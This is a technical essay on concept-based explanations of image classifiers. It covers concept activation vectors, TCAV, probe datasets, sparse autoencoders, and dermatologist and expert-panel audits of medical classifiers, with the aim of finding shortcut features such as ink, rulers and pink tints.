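The band-aid's direction is (1, 0), but the first neuron alone detects it poorly because a bright photograph also raises that neuron's activation. Subtracting the second neuron's activation cancels the brightness and leaves exactly 1 with a band-aid and 0 without one, so the best separating vector is (1, −1). This vector is 45 degrees from the band-aid's direction because its second component serves only to cancel brightness.

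This error can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the rest of the network computes the score (first neuron) + 2 × (second neuron), so a band-aid raises the score by 1. But a step along the separating vector changes the score by 1 − 2 = −1, so the engineer would conclude that band-aids lower it.

Pahde and colleagues' remedy is to turn the regression around. An ordinary concept vector comes from predicting the label from the activations. Their pattern-based vector comes from predicting the activations from the label. When the label is just "present" or "absent", the result is very simple:

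*v* = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

In the example, brightness averages out and the difference of means is (1, 0), which is correct. This only works if the two groups are equally bright on average. If the photographs with band-aids are brighter, the difference will include some brightness too, so a pattern-based vector still depends on well-chosen examples.

The researchers tested both kinds of vector on three datasets in which they controlled the concept, so they could measure its true direction. Pattern-based vectors were closer to that direction than separating vectors in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on all three datasets. Separating vectors were better at detecting whether an image contained the concept. A separating vector is therefore the better choice for finding images with band-aids, and a pattern-based one is better for measuring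 how band-aids affect the score.

### The TCAV score

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, is Kim and colleagues' method for measuring how a concept affects a whole class. For each image *x* of the class, it calculates how the class score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the concept vector *v*. This is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

where *h* is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The TCAV score is the fraction of the images for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

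Take "blue-whitish veil" and ten images of melanomas, with these derivatives of the melanoma score:

+0.8, +0.5, +1.2, −0.1, +0.3, +0.2, −0.4, +0.9, +0.1, −0.2

Seven of the ten derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.7. The score doesn't depend on their size, so ten derivatives of +0.001 would give a concept the highest possible score, 1.0, even though it hardly affects the network's output.

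Whether a score of 0.7 is high depends on the scores of meaningless vectors. Even a linear classifier trained on randomly labelled images produces a vector, whose score may be far from 0.5. Images of one class often have similar gradients, so a random vector may align with most of them or with hardly any.

Suppose the engineer fits the veil vector five times, each time with different random images for comparison, and gets scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. Five vectors fitted to random labels score 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5.

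Kim and colleagues test whether a concept's average score differs from 0.5, typically over 500 runs. Here five runs are already enough for a significant difference, with a *p*-value of about 0.003. Lucieri and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of 50 random vectors. With the five random vectors here, that comparison gives a *p*-value of about 0.16, which is not significant. It would become significant with enough runs, because it also compares averages. But four of the five random vectors have scores at least as far from 0.5 as the veil's average, so a score of 0.7 is not unusual in this network.

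There is some evidence that TCAV works when the answer is known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people who were shown heat maps instead correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time. The four networks are simple control classifiers, which are trained so that the real basis for their decisions is known. Researchers have since also tried TCAV on control classifiers for melanoma.

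The kind of vector also affects the TCAV score. Pahde and colleagues generated pictures of birds in which one body part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class and the other parts varied at random. Any accurate network had to use the defining part, so its score should have been far from 0.5. With pattern-based vectors, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks. With separating vectors, this happened in only one network, and the scores for the other two were closer to 0.5, which understated how much those networks depended on the part.

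Lucieri and colleagues found that three signs on the melanoma checklist, atypical pigment networks, irregular streaks and the blue-whitish veil, all pushed the classifier towards "melanoma" and away from "mole", as a dermatologist would hope. An expert list can also expose a sign that a network misuses. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For mild cases, TCAV gave a high score to a sign of more severe disease, and the network did often grade mild cases too high. But a good result on an expert list is evidence only about the concepts on that list. Lucieri and colleagues' classifier may also have used rulers, which their test could not have shown because rulers were not on the checklist.

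### How much depends on the probe dataset

The labelled images that link concepts to activations are called the probe dataset. Researchers often choose one simply because it has the labels they need. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this choice matters in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, using each of two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

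They first labelled individual neurons with NetDissect, a tool that names a neuron after the concept whose location in the images best overlaps with the neuron's activity. Of 123 neurons, 69 received very different names from the two datasets. (The paper's main text gives 60, but the appendix, which lists every neuron, gives 69.) One neuron was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts, which could have explained the different names.

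Explanations of whole classes also changed. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also an important concept for cornfields. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k's.

For 32 fairly common concepts, the two vectors for each concept, learned from different datasets, had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. The disagreement looks very much like the flaw in separating vectors, which Ramaswamy and colleagues used. These vectors also have to cancel out the background, which differs between the datasets, so they may differ even where the network represents the concept in only one way. Nobody seems to have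 repeated the comparison with pattern-based vectors, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement would remain.

The researchers also estimated how much of the network's behaviour an explanation could capture at most, by retraining only the last layer to copy the network's own predictions on the probe images. The copy could use all the features in the layer before, but it agreed with the original on only 63.7% of Pascal images and 75.7% of ADE20k images. For a bird classifier tested with probe images like its training data, agreement was 89.3%. The researchers advise choosing probe images that resemble the training data. For a melanoma classifier, that means dermoscopic images, including ones with ink and rulers.

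#### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising showers, then showers should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. They measured how well a linear classifier could detect each concept from a network's features, using average precision adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a popular dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

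Each of ten scenes examined more closely had at least one such concept among the five most important in its explanation. All five concepts for "bathroom" (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were harder to detect than bathrooms themselves. The network may well recognise bathrooms in some other way, and the five concepts may appear in the explanation only because bathrooms contain them.

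Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is sensible for a published explanation but risky when searching for shortcuts. Their classifiers used features from the second-to-last layer, where a small object or a slight colour cast may no longer be easy to detect, even if an earlier layer responded to it. An engineer can check several layers before dropping a concept.

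#### How many concepts people can use

In the last part of the study, 125 people recruited online saw photographs with lists of concepts. They ticked the concepts they could see and then guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
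| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images, no concepts | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants' median time was higher with longer lists, but their guesses were no better, and no list led to much better guesses than just showing examples. When participants could choose between explanations of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and saw how often each was correct, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and 6% chose 64. The researchers conclude that explanations should stay below about 32 concepts.

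Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers suspect that developers looking for a fault would accept longer explanations. More importantly, the limit applies to what people read, so an engineer can test a thousand concepts and show a dermatologist the ten with the largest effects.

### When the real reason isn't on the list

A missing concept can affect an explanation in two ways. Suppose, for example, that a network gives a melanoma score of 2 to every image with ink and 0 to every other image. The concept set contains "irregular border" but not "ink", and the probe dataset has 50 lesions with irregular borders and 50 with smooth borders.

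If 25 images in each group have ink on them, both groups have an average score of 1. The explanation is then empty, because borders make no difference to the average and ink, the real reason, is not one of the named concepts.

If there is ink on 40 of the irregular lesions and 10 of the smooth ones, the average scores are 1.6 and 0.4. The explanation now attributes a 1.2 increase in the score to irregular borders, although the network doesn't respond to borders. Concept vectors have the same problem. A "border" vector fitted to these images will point partly towards ink, so TCAV will show that the network is sensitive to that vector.

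The second outcome is more dangerous for repair work because a dermatologist would accept irregular borders as a medical reason, whereas an empty explanation at least shows the engineer that something is missing.

Several real cases look like this, though they are harder to prove. A network is unlikely to recognise a hockey arena by Pascal's "plaything" and "road", which were probably the closest labels available. Lucieri and colleagues found that "atypical pigment network" raised the score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They suggest that the classifier may have mistaken the growth's own net-like structures for that concept, as the two look similar but slightly different. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, evidently because the vector also represented CEOs' suits.

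Networks that base their predictions on a fixed list of concepts have a related problem, which Sinha and Zhang call concept leakage. The values such a network gives to the listed concepts can also encode extra information about the image. One proposed cause is that the list is too short to carry all the information the task needs. One remedy is to add discovered concepts to the labelled ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and ConceptScope

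Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites the activations of another network as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For an activation vector *z*, it calculates

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*z*) and *ẑ* = *W*₂*f*

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ to make ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁ as small as possible. The first term is the error in rebuilding *z* from the features. The second is the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Each feature has its own direction in *W*₂, which serves as a discovered concept vector.

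Choi and Lim (2025) used this method in *ConceptScope* to look for bias in image datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer of CLIP, a general model of images and text, and gave it at least 16 times as many features as the layer has activations. They then used a language model to name each feature based on the images that activated it most.

ConceptScope then sorts the features for each class. It masks the region where a feature is active, then masks everything else, and measures how each change affects CLIP's confidence in the class. Features with unusually large effects count as target concepts, such as the shell of a sea turtle, and the rest count as context. A context feature is a bias concept if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above that of the other context features. The beach is a bias concept for the leatherback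 sea turtle in ImageNet, where about 75% of the photographs show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

On three benchmarks with known biases, ConceptScope matched or beat the earlier methods. On the hardest, NICO++, 73% to 74% of the images it retrieved for a bias contained the biased feature, compared with 60% to 67% for the next best method. It also found biases that nobody had annotated. In ImageNet, necklaces often appear on mannequins, and bridegrooms often appear in East Asian settings. In SUN397, a collection of scenes, ice rinks are often in New York. ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class.

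These are facts about datasets, and a network trained on a biased dataset may not have learned the bias. Choi and Lim therefore split ImageNet's test images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and tested 34 trained networks on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, and lower when only the target concept was strong. This suggests that many networks use the usual surroundings, although photographs in unusual surroundings may be harder for other reasons.

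ConceptScope can miss hidden reasons for a network's decisions because it uses CLIP to determine which concepts are essential to a class. If CLIP relied heavily on beaches to recognise sea turtles, ConceptScope could classify the beach as a target concept and leave it off the list of biases. The masking also brings back the problem of unnatural images. The features are also limited by what CLIP has learned. Individual features detected objects well (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect) but textures and facial emotions much less well (0.57 and 0.55). For medical images, Choi and Lim advise training the autoencoder on those images, perhaps with a more suitable model than CLIP.

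### Running two concept sets side by side

Expert lists and discovered concepts have nearly opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both and look at where they differ. The following procedure combines steps from the studies above, though the combination is a suggestion rather than an established method.

1. Choose probe images that resemble the training data, artefacts included.
2. Fit a pattern-based vector for each expert concept, along with at least 50 vectors for random labels.
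3. Train a sparse autoencoder, or run a matrix factorisation, on the same layer of the same network. Using the network's own activations rather than CLIP's keeps the search on what this network represents.
4. Match the two sets. For each expert concept, find the discovered feature whose activation best predicts the expert's label on images not used for fitting. Count it as a match if the AUC is above a limit fixed in advance, such as 0.85.
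5. Calculate how much each concept and feature moves the class score, and compare the results with those of the random vectors.
6. Examine everything that appears in only one set.

When a concept appears only on the experts' list, the network may never have learned it. A linear classifier trained to detect the concept from each layer's activations can test this. If it fails at every layer, the network probably doesn't use the concept. If it succeeds at any layer, the discovery method has probably merged the concept with another or spread it over several features, and the expert vector is the better tool.

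Shortcuts are most likely to be found among the features that only the discovery method finds. In a melanoma classifier, these features might resemble the neurons that Dreyer and colleagues linked to scale bars, band-aids and reddened skin. Someone has to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Dalal and colleagues add a useful check on that name. A feature called "sky" should be active when there is sky and inactive for rivers and skyscrapers. Some of these features will be noise, and a few may be valid signs that doctors have no word for.

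Once a feature has a name, it can be added to the list of concepts. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues show how to collect examples without searching the whole dataset by hand. They fit a vector to a few images with an artefact, rank all other images by how far their activations extend along it, and have people check the highest-ranked images. They then use the corrected labels to fit a better vector and repeat the process.

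The engineer can then test whether the enlarged list is still missing something. As in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, a simple model predicts the network's outputs from the listed concepts alone, and its accuracy is compared with that of a retrained last layer. If the last layer matches the network on 85% of images and the concept model on only 60%, the list probably still lacks something that the network uses. A small gap is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a listed concept may be standing in for a missing one, as irregular borders did for ink.

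## Having domain experts read the explanations

An engineer can't tell from a list of concepts alone which ones the network should ignore. Most engineers could guess that a ruler shouldn't affect a diagnosis, but few would know whether brown spots on the skin around a mole matter. They need a dermatologist to judge that, and they need the answers in a form they can count.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues developed a way for domain experts to read explanations in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), the audit of five dermatology classifiers that Rahman and colleagues summarise. They first tried three types of heat map but learned little, except that the lesion itself probably mattered. They then used counterfactuals, and asked two dermatologists to describe how the altered images in each pair differed. The final version of the study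 appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

### Five classifiers and ten image generators

DeepDerm is a copy of a well-known academic classifier that its makers compared to dermatologists. ModelDerm is also academic, and a later version has European approval. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition.

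For each classifier, the researchers trained one image generator on 20,260 dermoscopic images and another on 889 ordinary photographs of skin lesions, which makes ten generators. A generator takes a real image and produces two altered versions of it. The classifier should score one as clearly benign (about 0.05) and the other as clearly malignant (about 0.95). Training makes this sum as small as possible:

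realism error + 3 × similarity error + score error

The realism error is large when a second network can tell the altered images from real ones. The similarity error is large when the generator can't recover the original from the altered version, and the score error is large when the classifier's output is far from its target. The technique's inventors multiplied the similarity error by 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 3 because the differences between the original and altered images were otherwise too slight for dermatologists to see and describe.

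The pairs are only useful if every visible difference affects the classifier's score. Otherwise the dermatologists will attribute to the classifier a pattern that came only from the generator. In the original technique, the second network compared altered images with real images that had received a similar score. This rewarded the generator for adding anything common among those images, whether or not the classifier responded to it. The researchers removed the requirement for similar scores and tested the new version with a red dot. They put the dot in the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data but kept it out of the classifier's training data, so it should not have affected the classifier's score. The original generator changed the dot, and the new one left it alone. This is reassuring, although a dot in a corner is much easier to separate from the rest of an image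 than skin texture is.

### What the two dermatologists did

The researchers kept a pair only if its two images fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold and both dermatologists found them free of obvious flaws. An original image also had to pass this screening for all five classifiers. That left 92 ordinary photographs, and the researchers chose 100 dermoscopic images to match. Each image had one pair per classifier, which made 960 pairs in total. The dermatologists needed about half an hour to read twenty pairs, so one person would need about 24 hours to read them all.

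The two dermatologists worked separately. The researchers shuffled the left and right images, the order of the pairs and the five classifiers, so neither dermatologist knew which image had the higher melanoma score or which classifier had produced it. A dermatologist who knew which image had scored higher would look for signs of melanoma in it and might well find some.

For each pair, the readers chose the image that looked more like a melanoma. They then named every attribute that differed and recorded which image had more of it. For the first 100 pairs, they used their own words. The researchers then grouped these descriptions with the dermatologists' help, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one attribute, and turned the groups into a menu for the remaining pairs. The readers could still type in an attribute that wasn't listed.

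Asking experts for free text before giving them a menu makes sense when the aim is to find shortcuts. A menu based on the seven-point checklist would have been quicker, but it would have had no entry for a pinkish photograph. Grouping the descriptions still involves judgement, and DeGrave and colleagues accept that other experts might have grouped them differently. Combining "pinker skin" and "redder skin", for example, could have produced an attribute that ranked higher than either does alone.

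### From notes to a ranked list

An attribute's score is the share of readings in which a dermatologist noted it, calculated separately for each classifier and each direction. Suppose two dermatologists each read 100 pairs for one classifier, which gives 200 readings. If they note darker pigmentation in the malignant version 130 times and in the benign version 20 times, the scores are 65% and 10%.

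DeGrave and colleagues call a direction predominant if its score is at least twice the other direction's, which keeps small differences from being treated as findings. Darker pigmentation scored 65% for malignant and 10% for benign, so its predominant direction is malignant. If the readers had noted more hair in the benign version 40 times and in the malignant version 25 times, the scores would be 20% and 12.5%, and hair would have no predominant direction.

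Sorting the attributes by score ranks them for each classifier. To find the ten most important overall, the researchers added each attribute's ranks across the five classifiers and chose the lowest totals. Darker pigmentation of the lesion ranked first for every classifier, on both types of image, so its total was 5, the lowest possible. Adding ranks favours attributes that many classifiers share. For example, skin grooves influenced only Scanoma and ModelDerm and were not in the overall top ten for dermoscopic images. An engineer repairing one product should therefore read that product's own list.

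### What the classifiers shared with dermatologists

The table shows some of the main results. For comparison, the researchers reviewed the medical literature and asked two dermatologists how they use each attribute.

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical use |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Sign of melanoma |
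| Blue-whitish veil | Towards malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | In no diagnostic guideline, but may indicate sun exposure |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in ordinary photographs | No established use, but may indicate where on the body the lesion is |
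| Skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use, but may indicate location or age |
| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | None |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in ordinary photographs | None |

The classifiers mostly agreed with dermatologists, and with each other, about the lesion. They differed much more over the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image. ModelDerm also differed over the lesion, probably because its makers never trained it on dermoscopic images. It missed one melanoma partly because the lesion was dark, which a dermatologist would take as a sign of melanoma.

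A network can make an error for a sensible reason. Scanoma wrongly flagged one harmless lesion because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It wrongly flagged another partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture. Of these reasons, the engineer might want to remove only the last.

The final list of 45 attributes for dermoscopic images includes neither ink nor rulers, although both caused false alarms in the commercial product that Winkler and colleagues tested. The five classifiers could still be affected by them, because the method reveals little about features that are rare in the images. The generators may also be poor at some kinds of change, such as altering the size of a lesion.

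### How far the readers agreed

Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for the question of which of two images looked more malignant. With the images in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so a dermatologist and a classifier that agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of 0.5. Most classifiers agreed with the dermatologists more often than chance. For ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, kappa was negative, so the dermatologists tended to choose the image that the classifier considered benign. Scanoma had the highest agreement on both types of image, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

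The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. Two readers were therefore enough to establish the direction of most attributes' effects, but the percentages are rough. A third reader would help with attributes that only one of the two noticed, but would require about 24 more hours of a specialist's time.

### Testing the pink tint

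DeGrave and colleagues tested one of the suspected attributes, colour, directly. They chose it because a simple formula can change colour without changing anything else, which isn't possible for something like a pigment network. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded how each classifier's score changed. The directions of these changes matched the dermatologists' notes. For instance, pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma.

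The dermatologists had noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the largest average change in score was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm. How often a reader notices an attribute depends on how common it is in the images, how easily the generator can change it, how visible the change is and how strongly the classifier responds. A faint change with a large effect could therefore rank near the bottom of the list. An engineer should use the ranking to decide what to test first, and measure the effects before deciding what to repair.

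A similar test of brightness was inconclusive. Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs, and it was always associated with a malignant prediction. The classifiers could be responding to skin tone, which would be a serious fault, or to shadows and camera settings. The researchers darkened and lightened the images in three ways, and the results depended on the method. The dermatologists had described the change correctly, but a description of the image isn't enough to tell which real-world difference the change represents.

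### A wider panel

Dermatologists aren't trained in how a clinic selects its patients or why a camera produces pink images. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) examined classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Their panel included machine-learning engineers and social scientists as well as a specialist in each type of image, either an ophthalmologist or a radiologist.

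The experts saw one attribute at a time. The image generator, StylEx, has 5,952 internal controls. The researchers discarded 2,048 that made coarse or unrealistic changes, then turned each of the others up and down on 1,000 images. They kept a control if it changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in enough of the images, typically at least 10%, which left about ten per classifier. This avoids a weakness of the dermatology audit, because the researchers know that each attribute has a sizeable effect before any expert looks at it. The experts only have to work out what the attribute is and why it helps the classifier.

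Clinicians wrote the first descriptions. The social scientists then read these and added their own notes, and everyone reviewed all the notes separately before meeting to discuss them. Nobody had to agree, and the researchers recorded rival explanations when several were plausible. When people work in sequence, the first description can steer everyone who reads it, but they can also correct and extend each other's ideas, as they did with a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye.

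One attribute raised this classifier's score, and the engineers described it as eye makeup. The medical expert pointed out that women wear more eye makeup and have lower haemoglobin on average, so the classifier was probably using makeup as a proxy for sex. The wider panel noticed that the attribute was thicker, denser black eyeliner, and the social scientists suggested that the effect might differ with darker skin or other colours of eyeliner. The network also had an output for sex, and more eyeliner raised the score for "female", which supports the medical expert's explanation.

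#### When the experts predict the wrong direction

Another classifier predicted poorly controlled diabetes. It responded to the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea that is common in older people. The clinicians initially didn't know whether a thicker ring raised or lowered the score. They expected it to raise the score, because blood sugar tends to rise with age, but it lowered the score.

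Researchers who knew the dataset suggested an explanation. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Plots of the data supported this. If the clinicians had known the direction of the effect from the start, they might have found a medical reason for it, and the problem with the data could have gone unnoticed. Asking experts to predict the direction before they see it takes little effort, and a wrong prediction is a good reason to check how the data were collected.

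The panel's general knowledge also failed to explain the behaviour of a classifier that predicted from chest X-rays whether a patient was recorded as Black. A higher collarbone lowered the score. Collarbones appear higher in X-rays from portable machines at the bedside, and the panel expected these to be more common for Black patients, who are more often in hospital, so a higher collarbone should have raised the score. In this dataset, however, bedside-type X-rays made up 69% of the images of Black patients and 76% of those of white patients. This fits the classifier's behaviour, although Lang and colleagues don't consider the matter settled.

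Their paper is inconsistent about another attribute, exposure. In the results, overexposed X-rays raise a classifier's score for "abnormal", but in the abstract and discussion, underexposed ones do. An engineer using this finding to create a failing input would not know whether to increase or decrease the exposure. Recording the measured direction beside each expert's description would prevent this kind of mistake.

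#### Attributes that experts never see or can't name

The panel didn't have time to discuss every attribute. One expert in each field chose which to present, based on how visible, distinct and physiologically realistic the changes were. Selecting for physiological realism is risky in a search for harmful reasons, since a shortcut often has no physiological explanation. The experts still chose eyeliner, but they might have left out a stranger attribute. When time is short, it would be safer to choose the attributes with the largest measured effects, plus a few at random.

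For some attributes, the experts could see that something in the image was changing but couldn't describe it or explain why it would matter. DeGrave and colleagues similarly warn that people describe images in terms they already know, while a network may respond to patterns for which nobody has a word. An engineer can still use the altered images in the next round of tests, identifying each of these attributes by a number instead of a name.

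### Eighteen practitioners and a bird classifier

The closest comparison outside medicine tested engineers rather than domain experts. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) planted several bugs in a classifier for ten species of bird and gave it to 18 machine-learning practitioners. In the training data, for example, every photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other photograph did, but some of the test photographs of the species had no cactus.

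Each participant had an hour with a tool that offered several kinds of explanation:

- heat maps for single images, with the highlighted parts also listed in words
- statistics for the whole dataset, such as how often the network used "cactus" and how often it was right when it did
- a table of which species the network confused
- a search function for combinations of features
- a page of expert knowledge about each species.

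Participants could use these in any order. Two-thirds of them identified bugs. They found an average of 3.5 bugs along with a suitable fix, and the best found seven. The average may be too high, because the researchers omitted from their plots three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs. The study also had no comparison group without the tool, so it is better evidence of how people use explanations than of how much explanations help.

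Some participants began with heat maps and checked their ideas against the statistics, while others did the reverse. The two kinds of explanation revealed different things. The statistics showed that the network used red to recognise pine grosbeaks. Participants had to look at the image itself to see that the network had called one American goldfinch a pine grosbeak because the lighting made the photograph look reddish.

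Most participants started from the network's visible errors. Until the researchers prompted them, they rarely considered that the network might be right for a bad reason, such as identifying a woodpecker by the cactus beside it. This is a serious gap, because a shortcut that gives correct answers in testing is the kind most likely to reach users. One participant looked at a few images, decided that the network relied too much on colour, found more images that seemed to confirm this and then stopped looking. Only two of the 18 participants asked how the heat maps were made.

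None of the participants knew much about birds. All but one used domain knowledge, but not consistently. Two correctly worked out that the network was missing the difference in body colour between two woodpeckers, but they never opened the page on pine grosbeaks, so they missed another bug that arose because the males are red and the females yellow. An ornithologist would probably have mentioned this difference, but written notes only help with questions the engineer thinks to look up.

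### Who decides that a reason is invalid

Dermatologists can say that a pink tint has no bearing on melanoma, but many attributes are harder to judge. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues found no guideline that used brown spots on the surrounding skin to diagnose melanoma. An engineer might have removed the spots for that reason alone. The researchers later pointed to evidence that melanomas are surrounded by sun-damaged skin more often than harmless moles are. If that holds up, brown spots are a weak but real sign of melanoma, and the classifiers that treated them as evidence of malignancy had learned a sign that the guidelines omit.

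Balayn and colleagues note that the cactus is also ambiguous. Gila woodpeckers live among cacti, so a birdwatcher might reasonably use a cactus as a clue. But relying on it is harmful if the classifier has to recognise the same bird at a garden feeder. Whether a reason is valid can thus depend on where people will use the network. The product's owner should know this, but the domain expert may not.

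Experts sometimes object to an explanation for reasons other than its accuracy. The classifier that predicted race responded to how clearly the bones showed up on the X-ray. This may reflect bone density, which some studies find differs on average between racial groups. Lang and colleagues' panel refused to treat this pattern as a biological difference, because diet, environment and unmeasured features of the data could also produce it. A radiologist working alone might have recorded it as a known medical fact.

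It would be reasonable to let experts mark an attribute as undecided, and to have them give a reason whenever they call one invalid. "No guideline mentions it" is a weaker reason than "it comes from the camera". The strength of the reason matters because some repairs use experts' rules as training targets, and a mistaken rule would teach the network to ignore a real sign of disease. Undecided attributes should still be tested. Researchers can check the test itself with control classifiers, including those built for melanoma in 2026.

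## Deciding which explanations are true of the network

If ink and irregular borders always appear together in a test set, at least three different networks would give the same outputs on it. Testing them on photographs with only one of the features would distinguish them.

| Image shows | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | benign | benign | benign |
| Ink only | melanoma | melanoma | benign |
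| Irregular border only | melanoma | benign | melanoma |
| Both features | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma |

"It responds to ink" and "it responds to irregular borders" are both true explanations of network A's behaviour. The engineer should keep both explanations and test each feature on its own, because removing the ink from an image that also has an irregular border doesn't change the network's output. The repair should then remove the network's response to ink and keep its response to irregular borders.

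Only the ink explanation is true of network B. The engineer should discard the border explanation before planning a repair, even if it sounds sensible to a dermatologist.

Networks B and C are equally accurate on the test set, but for different reasons. The engineer can learn little about one from an explanation of the other, so they should keep track of which trained network each explanation came from. The engineer may also be able to ship C instead of repairing B.

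Real features are harder to switch on and off than in this table, and most explanation methods don't try.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists said two methods disagreed when they gave different top features, ranked the top features in a different order or gave the same feature opposite signs. All but one said that the raw importance values of different methods can't be compared.

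The researchers turned these answers into measures of agreement. Suppose one method ranks income, debt and age as the top three reasons for refusing a loan, and another ranks income, age and savings. They share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only income has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 1/3.

Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words on a classifier of news articles. For an image classifier, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored pixels.

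In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers compared conflicting explanations of the same prediction and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) illustrates this with the function

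*f* = 3*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + 2*x*₄

One type of method measures the contribution of *x*₄ by replacing it with values from other examples and leaving the other features unchanged. This gives 2*x*₄, with *x*₄ measured from its average. Another type fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. If *x*₃ tends to be about half of *x*₄, knowing *x*₄ also gives information about *x*₃, so this type credits *x*₄ with roughly 2.5*x*₄.

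Similarly, a method of the second type would attribute part of ink's effect on network B to irregular borders. That correctly describes what one can infer about the output from the borders, but it is a bad guide to repairing the network.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a three-step protocol for such cases. The first step is to check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. The second is to compare how they fill in missing features and what baseline they start from. The third is to estimate each method's approximation error by running it with much more computation. The methods really disagree only if all of this matches.

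Perfect measurement would not settle every dispute about faithfulness, because common tests define different quantities (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). One account might call an explanation faithful if the network's computation runs through the highlighted feature, and another if removing that feature lowers the score. Network A's computation, for example, runs through ink, but removing ink from an image with both features leaves the label unchanged. An engineer should therefore write down the exact claim before choosing a test for it.

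### Many circuits for one behaviour

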